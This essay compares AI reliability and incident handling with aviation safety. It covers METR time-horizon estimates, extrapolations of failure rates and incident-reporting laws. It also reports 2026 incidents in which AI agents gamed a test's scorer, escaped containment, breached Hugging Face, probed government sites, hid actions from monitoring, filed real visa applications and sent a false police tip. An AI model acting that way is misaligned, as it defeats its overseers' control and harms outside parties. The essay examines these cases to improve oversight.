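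METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes longer horizons mainly to models being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. That makes sense because one uncorrected mistake can ruin a long task. Princeton's consistency score might not pick up this improvement, since it compares repeated attempts and ignores how long the task is.

Horizons have become harder to measure as they have grown. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. A hospital or a court would surely treat cheating as a failure,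 so the lowest figure is the most relevant to them.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes METR's newest evaluations, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, puts the doubling time in METR's original chart at four months. It reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models do worse where the work requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

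### How long until one failure in a thousand?

In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent acting alone in a high-stakes setting needs to be right 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. A time horizon allows a rough estimate of when agents might reach 99.9 percent.

If a model is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50 percent horizon in hours. With a horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR thinks it can measure, the model would complete a one-hour task with probability 0.5^(1/16), or 95.8 percent, and fail about 4.2 percent of the time.

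To fail only 0.1 percent of the time, it would need a horizon of ln 0.5 / ln 0.999, or about 693 hours. That is 5.4 doublings away, which would take 22 months if the horizon doubled every four months, 16 months if it doubled every 89 days, and almost three years if it doubled every 196 days.

If the failure rate fell by 7 percent a year instead, as the risk of airline travel has, the same improvement would take about 52 years. Airlines improved faster when flying was more dangerous. Between 1929 and 1960, American airlines' fatal accidents per mile fell about 67-fold. At that pace, the improvement would take about 28 years.

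### Why that estimate is optimistic

If the assumption of constant risk were true, Claude Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon would be 32 percent (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of its 50 percent horizon, or 3 hours 51 minutes. METR's March figures imply that it is actually about 1 hour 10 minutes, so the model fails on short tasks much more often than it would under constant risk. On METR's curve, it fails about 19 percent of one-hour tasks, compared with 5.6 percent under constant risk.

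Some of this gap may come from how METR fits the curve. A few failures on very easy tasks can make the curve too shallow, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and raises the 50 percent one. Errors in estimated task lengths have a similar effect. When METR adjusted for the length errors, four versions of the curve gave 80 percent horizons between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes. The adjustment narrows the gap, but constant risk would still have predicted longer horizons, between about 2 hours 10 minutes and 2 hours 30 minutes.

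A task's difficulty also depends on more than its length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that lacks a skill can fail every time at a short task that requires it, even if it does well on long ones.

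METR's curve gives a more cautious estimate. The odds of failing a task of length *t* are (*t*/*h*)^β, where *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, β is about 0.59, so each doubling of the horizon cuts the odds of failure by about a third. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, each doubling would roughly halve them. The table compares both assumptions with aviation's rate of improvement, all starting from a 16-hour horizon.

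| How failures become rarer | Failure on one-hour tasks now | Wait for 0.1 percent | Each further tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, horizon doubles every four months | 4.2% | 22 months | 13 months |
| METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, same doubling | 16% | 4.3 years | 22 months |
| Airline rate, starting from constant risk | 4.2% | 52 years | 32 years |
| Airline rate, starting from METR's curve | 16% | 70 years | 32 years |

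Even the cautious estimate has AI becoming reliable many times faster than aviation did. But it assumes that the trend will continue to a time horizon of more than 100,000 hours, which is over fifty years of full-time work for one person, and the longest task in METR's suite is no more than 30 hours.

METR also tried a curve in which a model never succeeds more than 99.5 percent of the time, however short the task. It predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about as well as the standard curve did. If that limit is real and newer models do not raise it, failures will never fall to 0.1 percent, no matter how long the horizon becomes. METR's data are therefore not enough to determine whether failures will fall that low in a few years or never. The limit was partly inspired by research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, which means many human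 workers would not meet the 0.1 percent standard either.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar. But METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations that both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not fully independent. This makes their similarity weaker evidence than it seems. Neither horizon is a direct count of failures that happen once in a thousand attempts.

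### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can check the results. A doctor or lawyer usually needs to know what happened earlier in the case, and it may be impossible to tell right away whether the work was good. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when it assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

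Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. For making coffee in the real world, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only about two minutes. But METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it studied. If horizons in a field also double every four months, a field with horizons 100 times shorter would lag by a little over two years.

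A slower doubling time would matter much more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that progress on real research work is much slower than METR's chart suggests. He says the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of that chart predict. This is one commentator's reading of a few months of data from one company. If he is right, the estimates of two and four years are too short, even for the kind of work where AI is strongest.

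Failure rates also don't measure how much harm each failure does. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless, but a few are catastrophic. An agent that handles prescriptions could make half as many mistakes as its predecessor and still injure as many patients, if the mistakes that disappeared were mostly spelling errors. Airline statistics don't have this problem because they count deaths.

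### Counting failures on short tasks

The Princeton and METR results can both be right because they measure different things. Both groups find that agents succeed more often than they used to. The Princeton group also finds that the remaining failures are still erratic and that agents are bad at recognising them. A doctor who checks every answer benefits immediately from fewer failures. A hospital that wants an agent to act alone needs failures to be either very rare or easy to recognise in advance, and neither group has shown that agents are close to this.

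The most useful measurement would be the failure rate of successive models on short, consequential tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length. By the same reasoning, a 99.9 percent horizon would take about 3,000. The answer keys would also have to be almost perfect, because a wrong key makes a correct answer look like a failure. That standard is hard to meet. Rabanser and colleagues had to drop 24 of the 50 airline tasks originally in τ-bench because they contained errors.

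Testers could repeat and reword each task, as the Princeton group did, and record how serious each failure was. If METR's curve is a good guide, the odds of failure on one-hour tasks should fall by about a third each time the horizon doubles, and three or four new model generations would be enough to show the decline. If failures level off at around one in 200 while horizons keep growing, longer horizons are a poor guide to when an agent can safely work alone. The tasks should come from hospitals, courts and other places where people want to use the agents, because a low failure rate on software tasks would not show how often the same model gets a dose wrong.

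## Are AI failures seen, investigated and corrected?

Airlines became safer partly because people noticed failures and reported them to an authority, independent investigators worked out the causes, and regulators made airlines or manufacturers change what they were doing. The forecast that AI will earn trust slowly, as airlines did, assumes that AI failures are followed up in the same way. If they are, AI might improve faster than aircraft did, because a developer can replace faulty software everywhere in a day. If they aren't, heavier use of AI will cause more harm without necessarily making it more reliable.

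### How aviation learns from a close call

Most dangerous moments in flying end with a safe landing, so they are easier to miss than a crash. Airlines now look for them in data from flight recorders, which store thousands of measurements on every flight. According to UND, analysts can see from the data that approaches to a runway are becoming too fast or badly aligned before an accident happens there.

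Sometimes only the crew know about a close call, and reporting it means admitting a mistake. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood when they could safely descend, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. About six weeks later, the crew of TWA flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

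Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which accepts confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. NASA cannot punish the people who report, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person responsible reports them within ten days, but the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

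After an accident, an American airline must notify the NTSB immediately, and the board investigates. Under ICAO's rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. American law bars the use of the NTSB's conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages. A court can still hold the airline liable, but it must judge the evidence for itself.

The FAA must reply to the NTSB's recommendations but may refuse them. It can also issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners of an aircraft type to inspect or repair their aircraft. Regulators do not always act in time, as the second 737 MAX crash showed.

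The industry also makes changes voluntarily. In 1997, airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to search shared data for hazards. They agreed that airlines would not compete on safety, so an airline that discovers a danger has less reason to keep it secret.

Aviation regulators can track close calls without waiting for deaths. Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* reports that the NTSB's accident figures leave out close calls, but the FAA separately counts runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway by mistake. There were 33 incursions per million takeoffs and landings in 2023 and 26 per million in the first part of 2026. No government publishes a comparable rate for AI.

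### Why AI's harms are hard to see

AI can do a lot of harm in small amounts that nobody connects. Suppose a hospital writes 10,000 prescriptions a year and 1 percent contain a harmful error. That would be 100 errors a year on average, and chance alone would move the total by about 10 (the square root of 100) from year to year. If an AI tool raised the error rate to 1.1 percent, the average would rise to 110, which would look like an ordinary bad year.

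If 100 similar hospitals used the tool and combined their records, the expected number of errors would rise from 10,000 to 11,000. Chance would typically change a total that large by only about 100, so the increase would be clear. But someone would have to collect the records, count errors the same way everywhere and know which hospitals used the tool. Airlines share safety data for similar reasons, but a hospital whose doctors consult a chatbot privately may not know it has anything to report.

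People also tend to blame the person who relied on the AI. If a doctor prescribes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice, it will probably be recorded as the doctor's mistake. The doctor is responsible, but blaming the doctor does not reveal whether the chatbot is giving the same advice to others. Aviation had a similar problem with pilots who forgot to lower the landing gear, and the industry fitted alarms to warn them before they landed instead of only blaming them.

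Public databases of AI failures mostly record cases that someone has noticed and written about. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI started, held more than 2,000 reports of harm at one count, but several reports can describe the same incident. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases from the news. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. These databases can easily catch this kind of case because the user could see the mistake at once.

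These databases largely miss close calls, weaknesses that have not yet harmed anyone, and errors that look like human mistakes. They also cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody records how often people use a system without trouble. A rise in entries could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists are more interested in it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The paper counts both events that caused harm and events that could have. This definition would include the AI equivalent of aviation's close calls, but it would need limits, because almost any wrong answer from a chatbot could harm someone who believed it.

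### Who has to report

In 2025, reporting AI incidents was mostly voluntary. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that most jurisdictions neither legally required it nor had a standard procedure for it. Europe and some American states have since introduced reporting requirements or set dates for them.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Time limit | Applies from |
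|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | The developer | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company that supplies the system | The national market regulator | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
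| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The European rules for high-risk systems matter most where mistakes do serious harm, because they cover uses such as hiring, credit and parts of the justice system. They are also the last to take effect, because the EU postponed them in 2026. Medical devices have their own reporting rules.

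These laws leave much of the investigation to the company. The EU requires a supplier to investigate its own incident, although regulators can also make their own inquiries. None of the four duties creates a permanent accident investigator independent of both the company and the regulator. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety procedures, but this is a different task from finding out why a particular failure happened.

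The definitions of a reportable incident exclude many warnings. Under California's law, a developer has to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident that injures nobody has to be reported only if it meets another criterion, such as the model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A rule that required an injury would not have covered the United crew's close call in 1974.

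A short deadline also does little good if the company takes months to notice the problem. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. A 15-day deadline that began when Anthropic discovered the tip would not have shortened the two months it took to discover it.

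### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented AI failure of 2026 happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. Its agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research network. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.

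Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to their own agents. On 20 July they connected the agents to the attack, and the company said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

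OpenAI was therefore quick to report the breach once it understood what had happened, but it had missed earlier warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On 5 July, security staff opened an incident after agents overloaded an internal service. They repaired the service and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the agents' communication was. As before the TWA 514 crash, people who had seen the danger had not made it clear to those who needed to know.

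OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not used it on these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with the benefit of hindsight, but it suggests that developers could detect some AI failures earlier than airlines detect theirs, because each action an agent takes can leave a record that another program can check immediately.

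OpenAI also looked for causes in the way it trained and tested its models. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. OpenAI began training models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken or impossible. It also told the staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

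### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company's offices and read transcripts of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI did not pay them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

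OpenAI named attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get credit for tasks they had not properly solved. OpenAI also describes this aim, but the difference in emphasis matters for prevention, because hiding the answers more securely would not stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

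OpenAI set the limits of this investigation. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company had given the agents.

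A reader of the copy posted on the forum LessWrong objected that the outside investigation had far less access and editorial independence than the NTSB. The objection is fair, because the NTSB decides what to investigate, can demand evidence and can publish without an airline's permission. But the outside investigators added something the company's own report could not have, because they published findings to which OpenAI had given less weight.

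METR wants investigations to go further and examine whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. AI investigators would have one advantage over crash investigators, because they could run the same model again under different conditions if the developer had kept it. OpenAI kept the model chiefly responsible for the July attack and locked it away.

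### Two pauses and a second escape

OpenAI slowed its work while it made repairs. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, a pause that ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, but smaller runs and tests continued.

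On 20 September, another research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch also failed. This time, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and much of its testing and other internal use of them. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls this the second pause in three months. OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites during the summer, reportedly including a Medicare portal. The company disclosed the Medicare case months after it happened.

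The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training on 1 October, and announced the restart on 23 October.

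OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Withholding a finished model is stronger evidence of caution than promising to do better, because the company loses sales and time. But OpenAI made the decision itself and could reverse it without a regulator's approval.

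In October, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and many of them might never have known about it if the company had not reviewed its own records.

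### Washington asks to be told

The federal government at first relied on the White House accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that President Trump and leading AI companies agreed to in late September. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but no court could enforce them. On 4 October, he created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports.

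A few days after the task force began, Anthropic's failures became public. Besides the false police tip, one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August, instead of using a practice form as it was supposed to. None of the applications went any further, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The task force responded that telling the government was not optional and that it would not tolerate delays. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that the task force's statement specified no penalties.

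In mid-October, three federal agencies published guidance for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. According to Hoefer, the agencies count an agent's significant actions as incidents if it takes them without instructions and they compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They define near misses separately and set up channels for reporting them. They also ask companies to preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. The guidance is much closer to aviation's approach than a law that applies only after someone is injured, but companies do not have to follow it.

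Developers had already begun to share some information among themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The agreement could work somewhat like the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, but it is unclear exactly how companies use it. It covers only public safety and national security, so it might not cover a chatbot that often recommends the wrong dose.

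### Does 2026 look like aviation?

Substantial evidence supports a hopeful reading. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility the day after it traced the July attack to its agents. Within six weeks, it had paused some training, published a detailed report and let outsiders publish another. It then improved its monitoring, paused again after the September escape and withheld a model that failed its tests. Many airlines and manufacturers did less in aviation's early decades, when regulators were still learning how to investigate crashes.

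Incidents can also keep appearing in a system that works, because companies that start looking for a problem usually find more of it. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations, for example, came from a review it began after July. A long list of reported failures may indicate a safer system than a short one if few were reported because nobody looked.

Sceptics can answer that OpenAI took every important step voluntarily. It chose what to stop, for how long, which period outsiders would investigate and when its repairs were good enough. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight days after publishing its report on the July attack, and less than three weeks later another model escaped. In October, the outside evaluators had still not verified its fixes.

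OpenAI's first pause resembles BOAC's voluntary halt to Comet flights in 1954. In both cases, a second failure followed after the pause ended, though OpenAI had a much better idea of what had gone wrong the first time. After the second Comet crash, the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate. AI developers have no regulator that routinely decides when a suspended system may return to use.

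I would give the hopeful reading more weight for detection and repair than for independent investigation, and little weight for binding change.

These incidents are also weak evidence of whether AI failures would be noticed in hospitals, courts and banks. OpenAI and Anthropic could trace what their agents had done because the companies' own systems held records of it. If a patient dies after a chatbot gives a wrong diagnosis, there may be nothing to connect the two. A developer could therefore become very good at catching agents that break into computers and still not learn how often its chatbot's advice injures patients.

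### Separating investigation from blame

Several proposals would create a body like the NTSB for AI. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts called for a new federal investigative agency after the July breach. On 18 November, two members of Congress introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board would find root causes and recommend improvements, but it could not enforce them or assign civil or criminal liability.

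The argument for keeping blame out of investigations is that investigators need people to be candid. Hoefer points out that an honest report may show what went wrong, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. A victim's lawyer would want the same facts. If honest reports lead to lawsuits, companies may investigate less thoroughly or write down less of what they find.

But aviation protects those who report incidents less broadly than some AI companies might like. NASA's reporting system mainly protects individuals who admit honest mistakes that did not cause an accident, and courts can still make an airline pay after a crash. Excusing an AI company from liability because it reported an incident would go much further. It could leave victims without compensation and give the company less reason to prevent the next failure.

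The American government has not settled on either approach. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Emergent sells AI software and is not a strong source. If its account is right, the effect will depend largely on whether the relief covers only regulators' penalties or also claims by people who were harmed.

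Another objection is that an investigator is of little use unless someone can act on its findings. The NTSB can make recommendations to the FAA because the FAA controls whether aircraft fly. No American regulator has that power over general AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a model that poses an unacceptable risk. That is closer to grounding a fleet, but an emergency power would be poorly suited to correcting routine errors such as bad medical advice.

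OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory rules that include incident reporting and independent assessment (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A company can sincerely want rules, as aircraft makers did in 1926, and still prefer ones that suit it, so OpenAI's support is better evidence that a law is politically possible than that it would be strict.

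Investigators would also need access that companies may be reluctant to give. Brundage and colleagues propose outside reviews after every serious incident, with access to confidential records and staff. They also say that auditors do not yet have methods to rule out that a company is deceiving them about something important. Crash investigators face deception too, but they can check a company's account against the wreckage. An AI investigator may depend on the developer for almost all the evidence.

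A board that investigates major incidents would probably miss most errors in high-stakes fields. Bloomberg Government describes a proposal to require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and similar events, and to accept voluntary reports of near misses. James Higgins, the air safety researcher, suggests putting a button in every AI product that would send a report to the company and a shared safety organisation. Users could then report errors they notice, but patients who believe a wrong answer would have no reason to press the button.

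### What would show that correction works

Better detection can raise the number of reported incidents even while AI becomes safer, so that number can't be used to judge whether failures are being corrected. Developers could publish the number of unauthorised actions per million agent runs, checked in the same way for each model. They would also need to estimate how many they miss. Suppose testers secretly plant 100 unauthorised actions and the monitors catch 80. If the monitors also catch 40 real ones, the true number is probably about 50, provided that the planted ones are as easy to detect as the real ones. If the estimated rate, including missed actions, fell from one model to the next, developers' fixes would be preventing more than the specific failures already found.

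The next serious incident would make it easier to judge whether investigators are independent. They should be able to choose which weeks to examine, question staff, test the repairs and publish without the developer's approval. The hardest test would come if they recommended an expensive change and the developer refused to make it. A regulator would then need the power to keep the model out of use until someone had verified the change, which is the last step that AI now lacks.

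To show that AI in medicine and law is following a path like aviation's, hospitals and courts would first have to record when AI influenced a decision and then compare outcomes across many institutions. They would also need to show that a developer changed its model after they found a pattern of harm, and that the same errors became rarer afterwards. A few documented cases like that would be better evidence than many pauses in a laboratory.
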